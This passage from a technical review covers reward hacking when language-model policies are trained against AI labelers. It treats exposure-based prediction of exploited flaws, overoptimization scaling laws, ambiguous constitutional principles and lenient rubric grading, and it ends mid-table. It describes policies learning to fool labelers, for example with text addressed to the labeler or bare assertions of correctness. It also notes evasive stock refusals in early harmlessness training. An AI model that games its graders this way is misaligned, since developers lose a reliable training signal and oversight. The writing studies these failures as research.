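$N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw, and $f$ is the labeler's false-positive rate for that flaw. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of flawed answers the labeler rewards per step at the start of training. At 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2.13% of answers and is rewarded 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3. A flaw that appears in only 0.59% of answers but is rewarded 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.4. The first flaw should therefore collect more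 than twice as many rewards at the start, even though a test of the labeler alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

### Why hard prompts feed exploitation

Because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, an accepted answer counts for more when the labeler has rejected most of the others. If the labeler accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, the average reward is $q$ and an accepted answer is $1-q$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, and dividing by it gives the advantage of an accepted answer:

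$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This version divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which makes the values about 6% smaller than in the first section's example.

| Answers accepted in a group of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
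| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard prompt, a flawed answer may be the only one in its group of eight that the labeler accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.47. On an easy prompt where the labeler accepts six of the eight, the same flawed answer gets about 0.54. A rejected answer also gets a larger penalty on the easy prompt, with an advantage of −1.62 instead of −0.35.

Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, the advantage of a flaw is proportional to

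$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A flaw therefore spreads only if the labeler accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Suppose the labeler accepts a flaw 60% of the time. The expression equals 1.0 on prompts where the labeler accepts 20% of all answers, so the flaw spreads, but it is about −0.1 where the labeler accepts 65%, so the flaw slowly declines. As the policy's real chances of success fall, exploiting the labeler becomes the better strategy, even if the labeler is no easier to fool.

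### Predicting the first flaw before training

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a small policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The labeler's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A separate program checked the policy's answers against an answer key, but the researchers used these checks only for measurement.

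They looked at 14 types of flaw, all ways of getting an answer accepted without solving the problem. These included meaningless symbols, bare assertions that the answer was correct, and text addressed to the labeler. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses sampled from the untrained policy contained any of these flaws, so even a labeler that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03.

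The researchers therefore added the flaws themselves, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every flaw appeared once at each percentage. This let them change how often the policy produced a flaw without changing how often a labeler accepted it. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often each starting policy produced each flaw by sampling 4,000 answers on each set of problems. They also measured how often each labeler accepted each flaw by giving it the flawed answers to 471 problems.

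The 36 main runs used seven labelers. Four of them trained each of the three starting policies twice, once on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, and once on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time, for a total of 24 runs. The other three labelers, held out to test whether the results would carry over, added nine runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with no seeded flaws. Each run lasted 300 steps. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers containing it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

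The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the policy's most frequent flaw in only 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

All 12 runs used hard problems, where an exposure of about 2 could be enough for a flaw to spread. On easy problems, flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Early in training, the labelers accepted 14.7% of flawed answers on both sets, so they were not easier to fool on the hard problems. But each accepted flaw had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones, which fits the calculation above. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

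Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The first flaws to be exploited had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then. If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling a flaw's exposure should halve the time it takes. The fitted curve comes close to this, giving about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and about 67 for an exposure of 4.

### Predictions recorded in advance

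Many formulas can fit known results, so Lyu and colleagues wrote down their predictions for ten further runs before training began. In six of these runs, they seeded only two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one flaw, while either the false-positive rate or the frequency alone pointed to the other.

| Runs | Flaw exploited first | Its exposure | Other seeded flaw | Its exposure |
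|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | In 2.1–2.2% of answers, accepted 61% of the time | 3.3–3.4 | In 0.4–0.6% of answers, accepted 90% of the time | 0.9–1.4 |
| 2 | In 2.5–2.6% of answers, accepted 69% of the time | 4.3–4.6 | In 0.6–0.7% of answers, accepted 86% of the time | 1.2–1.5 |
| 2 | In 1.4–1.6% of answers, accepted 90% of the time | 3.2–3.7 | In 1.9–2.0% of answers, accepted 30% of the time | 1.4–1.6 |

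Exposure correctly predicted the flaw in all six runs. Exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time, though always before its midpoint.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one flaw blocked by a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in three of them, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth, the labeler accepted answers with the predicted flaw 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the flaw had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer, and it did not spread. Blocking the flaw that had dominated the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy found another.

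### A more accurate labeler that was easier to exploit

One labeler was a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and another was a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version judged the policy's ordinary answers better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original. But policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

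This happened because the fine-tuned labeler accepted two of the flaws more often than the original did, on 63% and 61% of problems compared with 13% and 37%. A normal accuracy test would miss this, because the policy almost never writes answers with these flaws before training. But higher accuracy doesn't generally make a labeler easier to exploit. Another labeler, with a balanced accuracy of 98.5%, accepted each flaw on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

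### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it stops being a good guide once training has changed the policy. In three of the six runs with two seeded flaws, the second flaw began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. The second flaw's exposure before training was 0.9 to 1.5, lower than that of any flaw exploited first.

This can happen because a flaw gains only when $f - q$ is positive, meaning that the labeler accepts it more often than the policy's answers on average. At the start, the labeler accepts about a fifth of the policy's answers, and many flaws can exceed that rate. Once the first flaw fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that flaw's own, so only a flaw with a higher false-positive rate can still gain. The second flaw had a higher rate than the first in every run with a later takeover. The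 policy also has to keep producing the second flaw. In one run, the better-accepted flaw had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and the first flaw stayed in place.

### How far the result extends

These experiments used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, one type of mathematics problem and 14 known flaws. The 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies. Flawed answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, far more than a developer would normally include, and the three unseeded controls showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about which flaw becomes dominant, but little about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

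Reinforcement learning can magnify a labeler's errors even without seeding. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that eventually gave only the same stock opening phrase in 94% of its answers. In another experiment they describe, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the labeler accepted.

The labelers in Lyu and colleagues' study also saw the correct answer next to the policy's, an advantage many labelers lack, and they still accepted empty answers. A labeler without a reference answer would also have to judge fully worked answers that are wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues found that labelers do this badly on questions they can't answer themselves. The same reasoning about exposure should apply to these errors, but they are much harder to list and count in advance than the 14 flaws Lyu and colleagues studied.

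### An earlier law of over-optimization

Researchers measured the overall effect of exploiting a reward several years before they could predict individual flaws. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with both the smaller models and the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

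For reinforcement learning, this formula described the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in the gold score since the start of training, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly true quality improves as the policy begins to move, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

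The values below are invented to show the shape of the curve, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

Training helps until the KL divergence reaches about 20. By 144 the policy has lost nearly everything it gained, and by 256 it is worse than when it started. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best score from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ (a later section covers the effect of labeler strength).

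Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by a distinction much like the one between random and consistent errors. Recall that the labeler's score $r$ is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

$$E[q \mid r] = E[q] + (r - E[r])\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

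If quality and error vary equally, half of any increase in the score is real, so the policy's true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The fall must therefore have another cause, and the researchers attribute most of it to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

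In the experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They calculated that replacing the reward model with a fresh one at regular intervals, for a total of $k$ stages, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. In the invented example, two stages would raise the score at $d = 8$ from 1.35 to about 3.6. The calculation assumes that the new labels come from the source of truth.

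### What later work has added

The formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Quality rose and fell as in the original experiments, and the formula fitted well. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is more certain than the exact formula.

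Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explained the early part of the curve and added the amount of preference data. Picking the best of $n$ random answers, when quality follows a normal distribution, improves quality by roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations, and the KL divergence of this selection is close to $\ln n$. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had observed. But a reward model fitted to $M$ comparisons contains only limited information about which answers are better. With a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

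$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further from the starting model stops bringing real improvement, and the policy may exploit the reward model instead. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best gold score grew with the amount of data about as the formula predicts. The growth was slow, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. A curve based on $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well in some settings. The experiments tested the law by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, not by training a policy.

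In both sets of gold-model experiments, the labels came from the model that defined the truth, so these experiments measure the errors of a reward model that has learned imperfectly from a perfect labeler. In AI-feedback training, the labeler's own mistakes add to these errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between their labels and what people really want, and say their law does not measure it. They also warn that the law may not hold for policies that, unlike the ones they tested, are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

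## What happens when the labeler misreads a principle?

If a labeler misreads a principle, the policy learns the misreading. During reinforcement learning the policy usually receives only the prompt, so the reward is its only information about what the principle means. If the labeler repeats the misreading, training magnifies it as it would any consistent error.

Suppose a developer wants careful answers to medical questions. The principle "choose the more cautious answer" is vague, and the labeler may take it to mean that an answer should never name a dose. The principle "state the maximum daily dose and warn against alcohol" is clearer, but the labeler may misapply it and accept an answer with no warning. Even a labeler that applies it correctly will reward an answer that gives the dose and the warning but invents a drug interaction, because the principle doesn't mention accuracy. Clearer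 wording can fix vagueness and a better labeler can fix misapplication, but neither adds a requirement that the principle omits.

### One rule, several readings

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words from vague ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no definite height at which it starts to apply. Many words in constitutions are both. The paper uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones. A labeler can hardly avoid this, since it has to give each answer a single verdict or score.

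In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often models interpret the same rule differently. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

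On 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. On two of these rules, they disagreed in more than 85%. One required the answer to recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with either subject. A soup recipe doesn't express any desire about humanity, so one model may pass it as harmless while another fails it for leaving the subject out.

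A single dissenter was enough to break unanimity, so He and colleagues also used a finer measure, the entropy of the verdicts. If $p_y$ is the share of labelers that give verdict $y$, then

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

When five labelers answer a yes-or-no question, the entropy of their answers is 0 bits if they all agree, 0.72 bits if they split four to one, and 0.97 bits if they split three to two.

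The researchers also instructed the models to read each rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which reading the model's ordinary verdict matched. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, but the tendency depended on the rule. Their verdicts always matched the broad reading for a rule about existential risks, while most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly. So a developer can't correct for the tendency with one general adjustment.

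Giving all five models the same reading instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though only a few of the twelve instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. In a separate test, one model read five other rules under each of the twelve instructions, and the researchers searched for wordings that made its verdicts agree. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced the average entropy of the verdicts from 0.41 to 0.03.

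A wording that produces agreement may still be the wrong one. Another revision turned a duty to discourage and oppose torture and slavery into a ban on promoting or condoning them, which reduced the entropy from 0.27 to 0.03. The soup recipe clearly obeys the ban, but it is debatable whether it fulfills the duty. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. nevertheless caution that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that the verdicts match what the rule's author intended.

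### Combining principles that conflict

Labelers can agree on which answer each principle favors and still disagree on which answer is better overall. Suppose a constitution requires answers to be correct, brief and friendly. Answer A is brief and friendly but contains a mistake, and answer B is correct but long and curt. A wins two to one if the principles count equally, but B wins if correctness takes priority. A labeler that receives all three principles at once has to decide how to weigh them. Constitutional AI drew one principle at random for each comparison, which would favor A two times out of three here.

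In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters how principles are combined. They had six language models propose principles that might explain the choices in three datasets of preferences between pairs of answers. They then tried to reproduce held-out choices in two main ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model cast a separate vote for an answer under each principle, and the majority decided.

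The model that read the whole list of principles and the majority vote based on the same principles picked the same answer only 73.4% of the time, where coin flips would agree 50%. The model matched the original choices slightly more often than the vote did, 64.5% to 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that part of this lead came from the model's own preferences. When they discarded weak principles and rewrote marginal ones, agreement between the methods rose to 78.4% and the gap in accuracy almost closed.

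The models also apply individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they favored the same answer about 73% of the time. When one model judged the same pairs twice, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models comes from randomness within each model, which mostly slows training. The remaining disagreement is more serious because it could cause policies trained on the same constitution to diverge.

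That last step is an inference, since neither He and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues trained a policy on the conflicting verdicts. Clifford and colleagues recommend that developers try swapping the labeler before training. If the swap changes the verdict on a comparison, the principles don't settle that case, and a person should look at the wording.

### An early case of over-training

Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiments trained policies on loosely worded principles. Policies trained for too long sometimes became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, in addition to giving the stock reassurance mentioned earlier. When a user asked whether white people are superior, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

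Reassurance fits the principle quoted earlier about a friendly person, so the labeler probably had no clear reason to mark it down, even when it was irrelevant to the question. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated reactions, and this seemed to help, although they judged the improvement by reading samples. The apparent improvement suggests that the wording contributed to the problem, but errors in the preference model could have produced similar habits. A later section covers another verbal habit, OpenAI models' overuse of words for creatures.

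Human labelers had caused a similar problem in Anthropic's earlier work, in which crowdworkers were told to choose the more harmless of two answers. The model trained on their choices often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that." The researchers think the instruction probably led the workers to reward evasion. The workers applied it correctly, since such replies are harmless, but the instruction didn't require answers to engage with the question.

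*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* uses "linguistic reward hacking" for cases where a policy satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its meaning. For example, it might write "I have ensured safety" without making the answer any safer. The survey presents this category as its own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

### A clear criterion, applied too loosely

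Rubrics reduce vagueness by replacing general principles with specific criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a labeler applies such criteria wrongly. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the labeler gives a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if it finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

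$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2. An answer that has the first feature, lacks the second and avoids the undesirable third gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. In the main experiments all the weights were positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the labeler credited.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They ran each subject once with a weak labeler, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, they used a panel of three more recent models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel never supplied rewards. Before training, the researchers compared each labeler's verdicts on the policy's answers with the majority verdict of the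 panel:

| Labeler | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Credited, but panel rejected | Rejected, but panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so the fourth column understates the false-positive rate, which is a share of only the criteria that the answer failed. The panel credited the untrained policy with roughly a quarter of the medical rubric weight. On that basis, the weak labeler accepted about one in seven of the failed medical criteria, and about a third of the criteria it credited were wrongly credited even before training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a cheaper candidate that the researchers did not use for training, wrongly credited more than 30% of all criteria in both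 subjects.

The weak labeler was probably still more capable overall than the 7-billion-parameter policy it trained, so misapplied criteria can be a problem even when the labeler is the stronger model.

### How the wrong credits grew

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the labeler credited now but had not credited at the previous check, using 300 test prompts per subject. They called a new credit incorrect only if all three panel models rejected it, and calculated

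$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak labeler, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong labeler, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

A rising rate can mean that the labeler is giving more wrong credits or that the policy is running out of real improvements. A criterion can also count as new more than once if the policy loses it and then regains it. But the scores confirm that training had stopped helping. In the medical run with the weak labeler, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the labeler's reward kept rising.

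HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The policy trained by the weak labeler improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then declined to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained by the strong labeler reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak labeler on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned more reward according to the panel, but they were no less likely to learn from the labeler's mistakes. Both exploitation rates again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

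### Three kinds of misreading

To find out why the labelers gave wrong credits, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the labeler's explanation with the panel's in each case and describe the mistake in a sentence. They then grouped the 53,447 cases into three kinds. A real criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The three answers below are invented.

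| Misreading | Share of wrong credits | An answer that the labeler might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | States that plasma increases more than red cell mass, but never mentions dilution |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Mentions that blood tests often show mild anemia in pregnancy, from which a reader could infer the cause |
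| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Explains that the amount of blood in the body changes during pregnancy |

The labelers made the first of these misreadings despite clear instructions in the grading prompt to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer satisfied every part, except where the criterion merely listed examples.

The weak labeler gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the misreadings are general weaknesses of grading by rubric, not quirks of one model. The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because GPT-5.4 described all the mistakes and was also part of the panel that identified them.

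### How a lenient reading can remove half a criterion

In an invented example, a rubric for a question about a painkiller has two criteria. The first, with a weight of 5, requires the maximum daily dose and a warning against alcohol. The second, with a weight of 1, requires a cheaper alternative. The policy gives the dose in every answer but has room for only one more item, so half its answers add the warning and half add the alternative. The lenient labeler gives full credit on the first criterion for the dose alone.

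| Answer | Reward from a correct labeler | Reward from the lenient labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and warning | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Dose and cheaper alternative | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

In a group of eight answers, four with the warning and four without, GRPO gives those with the warning an advantage of +0.94 under the correct labeler and −0.94 under the lenient one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the 0.17 lead that the worse answers get from the lenient labeler has as much effect as the 0.67 lead that the better answers get from the correct one. If each update multiplies the odds of omitting the warning by 1.1, the share of answers that contain it falls from 50% to under 1% after 50 updates.

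The warning disappears because it competes for space with content that earns a reward. If there were room for everything, the lenient labeler's rewards wouldn't train the policy to drop the warning or to include it. That was probably the more common outcome in the experiments, since the weak labeler's medical policy made its answers about four times as long, which left more room. Partly satisfied criteria are also likely to have high exposure from the start. Ordinary policies routinely write answers that cover only half of a requirement, whereas Lyu and colleagues had to add their flaws by fine-tuning.

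### How far to trust the reference panel

The panel consists of language models, so the exploitation rate measures disagreement with other models rather than error itself. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections. It is a lower bound only if the three models rarely make the same mistake, and the similarity studies described earlier give reason to doubt that. Each panel member agreed with the majority verdict of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The researchers say they can't rule out errors that the panel shares with the labelers.

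The models were compared with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the experts' verdicts support calling it the weaker labeler.

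But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong labeler, scored just over 80 in both subjects, about the same as the panel. When it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, the labeler may sometimes have been right. The evidence that policies also exploit strong labelers is therefore weaker than the evidence that they exploit the weak one. The comparison also used different rubrics, and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it shows how well the panel grades in general, not how well it graded these policies.

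### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a better score on the rubric meant a better answer. They took the medical policy trained by the strong labeler and compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

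| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that required an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being accurate or avoiding something undesirable. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

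During training, the share of required content that the answers included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while their score on accuracy and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to the same prompt included more of the required content, they made more factual claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much required content they included. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from the policy making more claims, not from a higher error rate per claim.

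These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain a policy on a more balanced rubric to confirm the cause. Replacing the weak labeler with the strong one did reduce the decline in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

It is debatable whether the trained policy was really worse. The judges had no rubric, but they were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favor the untrained model's style. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the same trained policy improved considerably, although most of those criteria also reward content. No human readers compared the two sets of answers, so the experiment can't establish which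 a doctor or patient would prefer. It does show that correct grading by a rubric can push a policy away from what the same graders value under another reasonable instruction.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that requires no labeler. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's answers still depend on seeing the rubric.

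To calculate the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in view ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and once without it ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

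The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. A value of −0.3, for example, means that removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less likely on average. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

This works because the policy could already follow the criteria when it was shown them. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its instructions, about twice the highest score the policy trained by the weak labeler reached without the rubric. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so answers written with the rubric provide a fairly stable target.

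In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak labeler, the gap stalled or widened again after the panel's reward peaked, although judging by the labeler's own reward, training should have continued. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. This was also true of the larger policies. The gap came closest to zero on the same step as the panel's peak for the policy with 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps before it for the one with 32 billion.

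A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it can't show which criteria the labeler misread. It also takes the rubric as the target, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong labeler, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel models, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers.

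## Which of a labeler's blind spots does the policy inherit?

A policy inherits a blind spot if it can predict when the labeler will err from the question or from the form of its own answer. If the labeler wrongly accepts one answer to one question, the policy may memorize that answer, but this has almost no effect on other questions. If the labeler rejects right answers to a whole kind of question, the policy can learn to avoid such questions, including ones that never appeared in training.

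Yue and Vance (2026) traced this difference in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". They trained each policy on 750 questions from one of three public collections, then tested it on about 750 others. The labelers included five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw the question and the policy's answer but no reference answer. Other runs used an answer key, a much stronger labeler, or artificial labelers with errors the researchers had placed by hand.

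### Why the labelers had to be strict

The policy received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the labeler accepts the policy's answers to a question with probability $a$, the average reward for answering is $a$, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when $a$ is above one half. With a perfect labeler, the policy should learn to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

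Each labeler gave a probability that an answer was correct, and by default it accepted any answer it rated above 50%. At this threshold, the labeler Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. After training on these verdicts, Llama almost never said "I don't know" and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

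The researchers therefore raised each labeler's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers, or as many as the answer key did. Strictness has an unavoidable cost. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the labeler accepts only a smaller share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least this share of the right ones:

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

On PopQA, one of the three collections, 83% of Llama's answers were right. A labeler that accepted only 35% of all answers therefore had to reject at least 58% of the right ones, however accurate it was, and its blind spots determined which right answers it rejected. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it at the strictest setting, which required about 98%.

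### Errors about single answers

To test whether a labeler's errors on individual answers spread to new questions, Yue and Vance built an artificial labeler that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern connecting them. After training, this labeler accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned many of the particular wrong answers that earned a reward. On new questions, the labeler accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, which is what chance would give.

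Real labelers produced a similar result. On training questions, a labeler was 34 percentage points more likely than other labelers to accept wrong answers from the policy it had trained. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

The researchers compared several kinds of error by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the labeler did | Share of the effect that carried over |
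|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers that followed no pattern | 1% |
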